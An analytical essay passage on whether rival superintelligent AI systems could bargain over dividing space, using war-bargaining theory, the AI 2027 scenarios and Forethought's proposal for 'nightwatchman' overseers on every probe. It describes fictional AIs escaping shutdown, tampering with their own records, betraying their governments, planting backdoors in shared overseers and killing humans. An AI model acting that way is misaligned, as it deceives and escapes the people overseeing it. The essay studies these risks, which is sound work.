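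In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) describes Fearon's three broad explanations for why bargaining fails. The parties may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to a bargain, or they may be unable to divide what they are fighting over. All three could affect AI systems dividing space, but probably not equally.

### Hidden strength

If each side is too confident of winning, no division can satisfy both. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything, a bargain is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning total no more than 125%. If Agent-5 thinks it has a 90% chance and DeepCent-2 thinks it has 40%, they will fight. If the war would destroy only 1%, the limit is about 101%, so even a small disagreement can prevent a bargain, although the resulting war would waste little.

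Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war between them, because benchmarks provide little evidence about this, the two sides have never fought one, and AI systems may use surprising strategies in unfamiliar situations. The two sides may also analyse evidence differently, and each has a reason to bluff.

Some of these problems would remain between two AI systems. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 would have no earlier AI wars to learn from, and each might hide its best weapons, since a weapon can lose its value once a rival knows about it. But they would probably reason more like each other than like humans. They could also run copies of each other in a sealed environment, if each trusted the other not to study the copies for weaknesses.

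A fictional example suggests that such inspections might not resolve every doubt. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), an alternative version of *AI 2027*, the American government orders two rival AI systems to examine each other's memories and outputs for hidden goals. The honest system correctly becomes more confident that its rival is dangerous. But the rival has already tampered with its own records, and it casts enough doubt on the honest system to leave human experts unsure.

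Better information can also make war more likely. Powell points to the 1930s, when Britain was uncertain how much territory would satisfy Hitler. War came as Britain grew more confident that it could not accept what he wanted. Similarly, Agent-5 might attack if it learned that DeepCent-2 was a locust that would break any bargain once it could.

### Promises that a stronger rival could break

Commitment is probably the most serious problem, because the balance of power between two fast-growing AI systems could change very quickly. Suppose DeepCent-2 now has a 40% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources, but in six months its chance will be only 5%. Fighting now would give it an expected 32% of the original resources. In six months, Agent-5 could expect 76% from a war, so it would have no reason to leave DeepCent-2 more than 24%. If nothing can bind Agent-5 to a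 more generous promise, DeepCent-2 does better by attacking now.

Powell finds that such large, rapid shifts are common to several causes of war that seem different. Goldstein expects these shifts between humans and AI systems because AI capabilities can grow suddenly, especially if the systems improve themselves. Two AI systems whose industries double every month have the same problem. States can sometimes ease it by compensating a declining rival while that rival is still strong, but Agent-5 owns almost nothing yet compared with what the two are dividing. Its best immediate offer might be to let DeepCent-2 launch first towards an agreed set of galaxies.

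Sometimes a bargain changes the balance of power. Fearon's example is the Golan Heights, high ground that would give its holder a military advantage in the next dispute. In a space race, Mercury and the orbits closest to the Sun would give a similar advantage, because whoever controlled them could build faster and shade its rival's collectors. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 might therefore find it easier to divide 20 billion distant galaxies than to divide Mercury.

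The advantage of striking first creates another commitment problem. Suppose the two systems are equally strong, a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, and striking first raises the attacker's chance of winning from 50% to 65%. Each system expects a surprise attack to leave it with 52% of the original resources. Both would still prefer an equal division to war, but no division gives each side at least 52%, so at least one is always tempted to attack. In this example, the problem arises when striking first adds more than 12.5 percentage points to the chance of winning. An advantage that large could easily exist while both industries were in the same solar system.

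Even a peace that both sides keep could be worse for them than war. Powell describes states that fight because permanent deterrence would use more resources than trying to eliminate the threat. Two equal AI systems that divided the universe would both do better on average by fighting if guarding the border would use a larger fraction of their resources than a war would destroy.

### Stakes that resist division

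Most of the reachable universe is easy to divide because there are billions of galaxies, and giving one more or one fewer to either side barely changes its share. Division works less well for a few things, including control of the Sun and goals that apply to the whole universe. For example, a system whose goal is to have no suffering anywhere achieves only part of that goal by controlling half of the galaxies if its rival fills the other half with suffering.

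Powell argues that disputes over a prize that can't be divided are commitment problems. As long as fighting is destructive, both sides prefer some arrangement to war, even without dividing the prize. For example, they could draw lots, giving each side the same chance of winning as it would have in the war, and avoid the destruction. The difficulty is making the loser accept the result.

Drawing lots could be better than dividing the resources. If both systems value resources in proportion to the square of their mass, as Dai suggested for black holes, a 50% chance of getting two nearby galaxies is worth twice as much to each side, on average, as taking one galaxy each. A joint project would avoid the gamble if the two systems could agree on what to build.

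### Regions, quotas and joint successors

The simplest bargain would divide space by region. Agent-5 could take every galaxy on one side of a plane through the Sun, and DeepCent-2 every galaxy on the other. For an unequal split, one system could take a cone containing the agreed fraction of the sky. A probe heading into the other system's region would clearly break the agreement, and most galaxies would have a single owner, which should make them easier to defend. If the systems were equally strong, one could draw the boundary and the other could choose a side.

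Both systems would have to expect the same boundary to hold. Goldstein uses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an obvious solution that each side expects the other to choose, such as a coastline that stops an army. He illustrates the problem with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to choose it too. Goldstein fears that humans and AI systems have too little in common to find such limits. Two AI systems could more easily find a symmetrical limit, such as half the sky each, but symmetry would not help much if the systems were unequal.

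A bargain could instead give each system a quota of resources, wherever they are. This would let the two systems trade things they value differently. If Agent-5 wanted stars and DeepCent-2 could make full use of gas, each might get nearly everything it wanted. But quotas need much more monitoring than a boundary does, because somebody would have to measure how much each system used in billions of shared galaxies, and a system could cheat a little in each.

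The most ambitious option is to build a successor that serves both sides' goals and let it replace both systems. This could remove the border and the need to guard it. It could also produce more value if the goals overlap. If a shared galaxy could give each side 70% of the value of a galaxy devoted to its own goals, the successor could give each side 70% of what it would get from having the whole universe to itself, compared with 50% from an equal division.

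However, both parents must be sure that the successor will want what they intended. Gatlen's *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of *AI 2027*, suggests that advanced AI systems might fear that even their own direct successors would be misaligned. A successor designed with a rival would presumably worry them more. Gatlen also finds the story's cooperation between Agent-5 and its Chinese rival implausible, because their power is so unequal and negotiation would be difficult.

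### The settlements in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings, which can be easy to confuse because both involve a jointly built system called Consensus-1 that does a different job in each.

In the race ending, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 each persuade their own government to build up weapons, and then propose a peace treaty. They tell the public that both will give way to a successor, Consensus-1, that wants America, China and everyone else to flourish, but Consensus-1 inherits the distorted goals of both systems. The two systems never divide space between them, because one successor acts for both. The Chinese system's goals are also represented in the resulting "utopia", but the story doesn't give details.

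In the slowdown ending, the American company shuts down Agent-4, the system that would have built Agent-5, and develops an obedient system called Safer-4 instead. DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it doesn't care about China and asks for an offer. Since Safer-4 and America are stronger, Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. Something like a game-theoretic calculation sets the exact shares, which the story doesn't give. DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth, so it lets Safer-4 do almost anything there. It would also help overthrow China's government for a few percent more of the resources.

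Here, Consensus-1 mainly enforces the treaty. The two systems also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries gradually replace their old chips with them. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as everything its rival has. Through the new chips, Consensus-1 would soon control enough of each country to track down any hidden data centres, so neither side needs to find them all itself.

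*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* gives specific numbers. In its scenario, Agent-4 escapes instead of shutting down and allies with the Chinese system, Deep-2. They face Elara-3, an American system that serves human interests. The table compares the three settlements.

| Story | Division of space | Job of Consensus-1 | What humans get |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | None stated | Pursue both systems' goals | Death for nearly everyone, with brain scans kept in storage |
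| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Most to Safer-4, the rest to DeepCent-2 | Enforce the treaty | Safer-4's part, under a world government that America controls |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | 50% to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4, 25% to Elara-3 | Enforce the treaty | Elara-3's quarter, under a US-led world government |

The last settlement is a good fictional example of Dai's argument. Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and they would probably lose an all-out war. They still get three-quarters of space, because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything.

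The terms look extreme if only the galaxies matter. A system that had a 90% chance of winning and valued resources in proportion to their amount would accept a quarter of them only if war would destroy at least 72%. If war would destroy very few of those resources, Elara-3's choice would make sense only if it valued a quarter of the universe at least nine-tenths as much as the whole, or cared greatly about the people who would die. Both attitudes are plausible for a system that represents humans.

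The bargain is also hard to set up. Making enough of the new chips takes nearly a year. For the first few months, the countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and inspectors guard against hidden data centres and weapons laboratories. Even at the end, the three AI systems are only fairly sure that they built the right goals into Consensus-1. The scenario's author tried two endings in which nothing like Consensus-1 enforced the AI systems' bargain, but ran into problems with both and was unsure whether this was due to a lack of imagination or something real about the situation.

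These stories show how a settlement could work, not how likely one is. They also make the hardest step fairly easy by assuming that each system can reliably build a successor with chosen goals. If the systems couldn't do that, they would have to rely on a boundary and on their ability to punish each other.

### What is left for humans

Even a small share of the universe would be enormous by human standards. Elara-3's quarter contains about 5 billion galaxies, or more than half a galaxy for each person now alive. If humans received only the Milky Way, each person would still have about 30 stars, and the AI systems would give up one part in 20 billion of what they were dividing.

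In the bargaining model, a party gets a share because the others do better with its agreement than without it. Humans who could neither help nor obstruct Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 would therefore get something only if one of the systems cared about them.

Humans have more influence while AI systems still need their factories, chips and permission. In both endings of *AI 2027*, governments have to approve Consensus-1 before it can replace the old systems. They could have asked for almost anything in return, but they approve a public treaty without understanding what the new system will do. In the slowdown ending, the Chinese government doesn't realise that DeepCent-2 has betrayed it until around 2030, when its own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress protests. The White House learns the terms before it agrees to the treaty, because Safer-4 reports the whole discussion accurately.

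Getting a promise in time would not be enough, because humans would be the declining power in such a bargain. An AI system that expected to become much stronger could agree to generous terms and abandon them later. Goldstein suggests limiting the growth of AI capabilities to slow the shift in power, and giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they would gain from trading with humans. Trade can discourage war, but only while humans have something that AI systems would rather buy than make or take. Building the humans' share into Consensus-1 itself would protect humans for longer, but they would need trustworthy AI systems to check that it was there.

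A system that bargains for humans also has to decide which humans it represents. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, a committee of perhaps 10 to 20 executives and officials controls Safer-4. AI 2027 treats it as plausible that the committee would eventually share its power, and also plausible that it would keep it. A settlement that gave "humanity" most of space could therefore leave nearly all of that share to a few people.

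A bargain between two indifferent AI systems could still help humans a little by removing the pressure to hurry. Agent-5 might need to dismantle Earth quickly if DeepCent-2 were about to launch, but if its share were guaranteed, it could wait a year longer and use Mercury and the asteroids instead. By Ord's figures, the two systems would lose about three galaxies in total from the delay. In the race ending, however, Consensus-1 has no rival and still kills the humans because they are in the way of its factories.

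## Whether a division would hold across light-years

While Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 are in the solar system, they can inspect each other's factories. Once their probes have left, an agreement to divide the reachable universe has to hold between colonies that may need millions of years to exchange a message. Governments on Earth mostly deter theft by catching thieves afterwards, which would work badly at such distances.

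### Punishment that comes too late

Suppose one of DeepCent-2's colonies seizes a galaxy that belongs to Agent-5, and Agent-5's nearest fleet is 2.5 million light-years away. The news takes 2.5 million years to reach the fleet, which then needs at least as long to arrive. By then, the colony has had more than five million years to prepare. If defence is easier than attack in space, the colony can probably keep the galaxy.

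Neighbours would have little reason to help. Forethought expects them to stay out of the conflict and strengthen their own defences. Suppose punishing the thief would take one galaxy's resources and prevent the loss of ten more galaxies among a thousand neighbours. Together the neighbours would gain ten times the resources they used, but each expects to gain only a hundredth of a galaxy, so none would do it alone. With only two AI systems, there would be no third party to help unless their colonies began to act separately.

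Forethought also mentions Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the length of a nineteenth-century voyage from England to Australia. In that time, light travels less than a tenth of the way to Alpha Centauri. Exact copies of one AI system might stay united despite much longer delays because they need fewer orders from home.

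### Trading with Andromeda

To illustrate the problem, Forethought describes a trade between Earl, on Earth, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to use some of his resources to make hedonium, a hypothetical material designed to produce as much happiness as possible. In return, Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl.

Earl can't easily check whether Andy is keeping his promise to run copies of Earl, because from a distance a computer running them probably looks much like one running hedonium. Even if Earl finds out that Andy is cheating, the news arrives 2 million years late, and Earl will have been making hedonium all that time. Andy's other trading partners may take even longer to hear about it.

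The delay alone need not ruin the trade. Suppose each side values what it receives at twice what it gives up. If Andy cheats, he gets the full benefit for 2 million years and then nothing. If he keeps his promise, he gains half as much per year for as long as the trade lasts. Cheating is therefore better for him only if the trade would otherwise have ended within 4 million years, or if he discounts the future by more than about one part in 3 million per year. Many stars shine for billions of years, so a patient Andy should keep his promise if Earl can detect cheating.

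Nobody can punish cheating in the last 2 million years of a trade, though, so if both sides know when that period begins, each has a reason to stop cooperating before then. But Earl's difficulty in checking what Andy's computers are doing seems more serious than the delay.

### Cheating while galaxies are unclaimed

Seizing territory differs from cheating in a trade because a galaxy can be settled first only once. A system that takes an unclaimed galaxy and can defend it may keep it forever, whatever its rival does later. Cheating during settlement is therefore close to a one-time move, and its effect depends on how much the cheat can take before anyone responds.

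Suppose Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 each have a base, d light-years apart, and have agreed to leave the space around them empty for now. DeepCent-2 breaks the agreement and starts expanding at speed v, as a fraction of the speed of light. Agent-5 finds out d years later, when the light arrives, and immediately expands at the same speed. If whoever arrives first keeps each site, and we ignore the expansion of space, Agent-5 ends up with

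(1 − v) / 2

of everything distant. That is 25% at 0.5c, 10% at 0.8c and only 0.5% at 0.99c. The distance between the bases cancels out, so Agent-5 would lose the same share whether its rival was ten light-years away or ten million.

The loss of future trade would rarely be enough to deter cheating. At 0.8c, DeepCent-2 gets 90% by cheating instead of the 50% it was promised. It would do better by honoring the division only if trade with Agent-5 made its half more than 80% more valuable.

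The temptation to cheat disappears once nothing is left to claim, so a division would be safest if both systems launched probes at all the galaxies in their shares on the same day. There are good reasons to settle space slowly and carefully, but leaving large regions empty for later would give a cheat much more to take.

### Harms that cross a defended border

Even if every border held, a colony could still harm others. It could race for whatever remained unclaimed, cause a physical disaster that spread through space, or fill its own territory with suffering.

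In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone of Imperial College London lists possible physical disasters, including self-replicating weapons and "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Vacuum decay is the clearest case, because no known defence could stop it. It could happen only if empty space is not already in its lowest possible energy state, and it would spread at nearly the speed of light.

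Stone's "vulnerable universe" argument is that somebody would eventually cause such a disaster if enough independent colonies were able to. Suppose there is a probability q that physics allows it, and that each of N colonies would then have an independent probability p of doing it. The total risk is

q × (1 − (1 − p)^N).

If physics allowed the disaster and there were a colony at each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe, a one-in-a-trillion chance per colony would make it practically certain. To keep the total risk below 1%, each colony's chance would have to be less than one in 10²⁴.

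However, the total cannot exceed q, and physicists disagree widely about q for vacuum decay. Stone, Saleh and colleagues contacted 105 researchers for *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) and received 20 replies. On average, respondents gave a 45.6% chance that the vacuum could decay at all. Seven answered between 70% and 95%, seven answered 10% or less, and six chose 50%, often because they thought nobody could know.

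The survey also asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger the decay if it were possible. Eleven of the 20 respondents said there was no chance, while five put it at 90% or more. The paper gives an average of 18.8%, which is probably a mistake, because the individual answers it describes would average at least 25%. In *Destroying the universe*, Damon Binder puts the overall chance that somebody could trigger the decay at about 25%, though he thinks it very unlikely with the resources of one solar system.

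Some respondents argued that if anything could trigger vacuum decay, the extreme conditions of the early universe would already have done so. This is a good argument against triggering it by brute force, but a weaker one against a carefully designed machine. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) calculates that the trigger would require about a thousand overlapping Higgs bosons, and that even extremely energetic collisions are exponentially unlikely to produce them in the right arrangement. But Strumia also speculates about deliberately creating an inward-moving wave of these particles, which nature may never have done. Small black holes are another suggested trigger, though *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse* (2025) finds that black holes formed by collapse would speed up the decay only weakly.

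The assumption that colonies act independently is also doubtful for AI systems. If all of Agent-5's colonies are exact copies, they will probably all make the same choice about whether to run a dangerous experiment. The effective number of independent decisions could then be close to two instead of 10²², though it would rise again if even a tiny fraction of the copies changed.

A reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objected to its title, arguing that a civilisation with even one solar swarm would be almost invulnerable unless current physics was badly wrong. On this view, space travel has "unacknowledged tail risks" but probably doesn't doom anyone. Another reader suggested that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light could escape any disaster. In a static universe, a disaster spreading at the speed of light would eventually catch any slower probe,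 but the expansion of space puts some places out of its reach. On Ord's figures, a probe that travels more than about 8 billion light-years can never get a message home, so a disaster it caused there could never reach home either.

The threat of vacuum decay could also upset a bargain, because even a weak system able to trigger it could leave everyone with nothing.

Suffering is a different kind of problem because it matters even if it doesn't spread. In *jordanstone's quick takes*, Stone guesses that if digital minds can suffer, the probability that some colony among thousands would create trillions of suffering ones is near 100%. Strong defences would make it very hard for anyone else to stop this. If Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 didn't care about suffering, though, neither would count it as a breach of their agreement.

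### A nightwatchman on every probe

If punishment comes too late, the alternative is to prevent violations where they would happen. Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent overseer, which it calls a nightwatchman. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used "nightwatchman state" for a government that only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

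In a supplement on governing space, *AI 2040: Plan A* briefly suggests that a nightwatchman on each probe could stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others. The scenario is by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July 2026 and described its main recommendation, to delay superintelligence until 2040. In August 2026, Forethought developed the nightwatchman suggestion into a fuller proposal that also covers physical disasters and extreme suffering.

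Others had proposed something similar. Forethought credits a forum comment by Avi Parrack and earlier discussions at the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed research centre in Oxford. *Probability of s-risk*, a forum discussion, describes overseers in each star system that have identical values and act mostly on their own, but could work together against an invasion by self-replicating probes.

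Forethought's nightwatchman would have several powers:

- It would stay stronger than everything else in its colony. To do this, it would monitor heavy industry and make sure that any new superintelligent AI either shared its aims or couldn't interfere with it.
- It would let a probe leave only if the probe carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed rules against wasteful racing.
- It would inspect computers and other resources closely enough to prevent prohibited activities, such as building a weapon that could destroy the universe.
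- It could enforce contracts between distant parties who had agreed to this. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could check that Andy was really running copies of Earl.
- It might collect taxes for shared projects such as scientific research or defence against aliens.

The rule about departures lets the system spread. If the rule never fails, every colony founded by another colony also has a nightwatchman, however many generations separate it from Earth. Very slow probes and those unable to copy themselves could be exempt. But the first nightwatchman would have to leave with the first probe capable of winning a race, because one sent later might never catch up.

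Forethought doesn't settle what the rules against racing should be. A speed limit would be easy to define but could sacrifice a lot of territory. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, coasting probes limited to 0.8c could reach only about a fifth of the volume they could reach at 0.99c. Limiting the resources each colony could use for launches would avoid most of this loss, though resource use would be harder to measure than speed. Once everyone had agreed who owned each galaxy, nobody would gain territory by arriving first, so the nightwatchman might need few other rules against racing.

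The nightwatchmen could also receive new rules by radio, for example after a vote or the discovery of a new danger. The expansion of space would eventually prevent these messages from reaching the most distant colonies. Forethought hopes that few updates would be needed if scientists had discovered most of the dangers before the first launch.

### What could go wrong with the nightwatchman

Forethought says that every nightwatchman needs "100% reliability", and a footnote explains that this means the expected number of failures over the whole future should be far below one. If one nightwatchman guarded each of 10²² stars, keeping the expected total to 0.01 failures would require each to have a failure rate of at most one in 10²⁴. Three independent safeguards that each failed once in 100 million cases would be enough in theory, provided any one of them could prevent the disaster. In practice,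 they might all share a flaw that their designers missed.

A shared flaw could be catastrophic, because each nightwatchman could overpower the colony it guarded. Using several designs would limit the damage but make it more likely that at least one was flawed. If each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using a single design means a 1% chance that every colony is affected. With ten independent designs, the chance of at least one flaw rises to almost 10%, but each flaw would affect only a tenth of the colonies.

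Whether it is better to use one nightwatchman design or several depends on the danger. For thefts of territory, losing a tenth of the colonies is much better than losing all of them. For vacuum decay, one unguarded colony might be enough to destroy everything within reach, so a single carefully tested design could be safer. Putting two different nightwatchmen on each probe, either of which could veto an action, would reduce the chance of missing a danger but increase the chance of blocking something harmless.

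A nightwatchman that worked perfectly could still enforce bad rules forever. Forethought worries that broad rules could prevent moral and social progress, while dangerous colonies might get around rules that were narrow or easy to change. The system for sending updates would be an obvious target for attack, since anyone who could forge a valid update might be able to rewrite the law across billions of galaxies.

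The property rights it enforced might also be unfair. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* criticises the AI Futures Project's plan to give people claims on space that they could later sell. The essay warns that the rich would buy up other people's galaxies, and compares this to post-Soviet Russia, where ordinary citizens sold their shares in state companies cheaply and control passed to a few people. It favours banning such sales. The AI Futures Project suggests a waiting period before people can sell, and considers distributing 10% of the resources immediately, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium.

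Distributing space in stages would leave time to correct mistakes, but most of the universe would remain unclaimed for centuries. The calculation for two bases shows that cheating brings the largest gains during such a period, so staged distribution would depend heavily on reliable nightwatchmen.

Another objection is that the nightwatchman might have to watch every large industrial site in a star system, which some people would consider incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought hopes that the nightwatchman would not need to watch individuals closely, and suggests matching the level of monitoring to the danger. Some tax evasion would be tolerable, but an attempt to trigger vacuum decay would not. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow rules.

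To limit these costs, the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlers had claimed every reachable star and the expansion of space had separated the galaxies. After that, a disaster in one group of galaxies could no longer reach the others. Forethought adds that most people might live after this point, in which case only a small fraction would live under surveillance.

But if most lives come after the nightwatchmen are gone, most of the suffering could come then too. Forethought acknowledges that an end date for the nightwatchmen would not solve this problem. Galaxies within the same group would also always be able to reach each other, so switching off their nightwatchmen would leave them exposed to each other's disasters.

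### Could distrustful rivals build one together?

Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 would each want to be sure that a night-watchman didn't secretly serve the other. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay by an AI alignment researcher, considers the same problem for countries on Earth. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) In the essay, the major powers first agree on a detailed description of the system's duties. They then watch its development closely enough to check that it follows the description and contains no backdoor (a hidden way for one side to take control). The author thinks that real arrangements might be only about half as good as this.

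Two AI systems might inspect code much better than governments can, but they might also hide backdoors much better, and the reward for a successful backdoor would be enormous. Suppose DeepCent-2 gets half the universe if it builds the nightwatchman honestly, all of it if its backdoor works, and 30% if Agent-5 finds the backdoor and the talks collapse. Cheating gives DeepCent-2 a larger expected share unless Agent-5 has at least about a 71% chance of finding the backdoor.

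The essay proposes instead that each side build its own overseer to watch the other. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 could put one of each on every probe, and allow probes and new industry only if both agreed. Neither system would have to trust its rival's design completely, because its own overseer could block a violation. But each could also block its rival's legitimate projects to extract concessions. The overseers would also have to stay evenly matched for a very long time, because if one became strong enough to dominate the colony, as Forethought's proposal requires, the other could no longer protect its side.

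A comment on the essay argues that banning war would also change what each side can expect if talks fail, because countries now bargain knowing they could go to war as a last resort. For property on Earth, the new fallback could be that everyone keeps what they have. Nobody owns the galaxies yet, so that fallback isn't available for them, and the nightwatchman's designers might have to decide who gets them before it can keep the peace. If DeepCent-2 expected to gain from threatening war, it would demand compensation before giving up that option.

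Even if the two systems succeeded, the result might do little for anyone else. Both would want to prevent theft and vacuum decay, but if they were indifferent to suffering, they would have no reason to ban it unless humans could still bargain for a ban.

### Waiting, built-in limits and defence alone

Delaying the first launch would allow time to design and test a nightwatchman, and by Ord's figures even a thousand-year delay would put only about 3,000 of 20 billion galaxies out of reach. Both AI systems would have to observe the delay, but they could check compliance far more easily in the solar system than anywhere else. A comment on Forethought's proposal suggests using the time to increase people's resources about tenfold at each stage and see what goes wrong, instead of dividing the universe immediately. After about seven more stages, each person would have a full share of the energy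 from a solar swarm.

Testing a settlement at home would still require rules about who owned what. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company could make a temporary technological lead permanent by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the Moon, planets or other celestial bodies as territory, but it doesn't make clear whether a company can own the material it extracts from them. It also has no procedure for dividing anything. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says people should start designing some institutions early, including a legal framework for property claims in space.

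*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* also proposes that its overseer block premature claims. The author imagines that England, in 1700, gave the other major powers all of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Nobody should honour such a deal today, because the people who made it didn't understand what they were giving away and had no right to speak for later generations. A treaty dividing the galaxies now might look just as foolish in a few centuries.

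A simpler option would be to build limits into the probes. Each could be designed to stay out of a rival's region or to stop making copies after three generations. Colonies could also consist only of machines that collected energy, with no independent minds able to change their plans. Such probes would need less surveillance than a colony full of people, but Agent-5 would still have to check that DeepCent-2's probes contained these limits. Once a probe had built an industry that could redesign its successors, something would also have to stop it from removing the limits, so a very reliable limit might closely resemble a small nightwatchman.

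A treaty without a local enforcer would be easier to write. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* proposes an interstellar "Planck Collider Treaty", modelled on the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, to stop civilisations from running particle colliders powerful enough to cause a cosmic disaster. But a colony that broke the treaty might destroy its neighbours before they knew anything was wrong.

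Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 could also rely on their defences instead of common rules. Defences might be enough to keep the division stable if both launched toward all their own galaxies on the same day, nobody could trigger vacuum decay, and neither cared what happened inside the other's territory.
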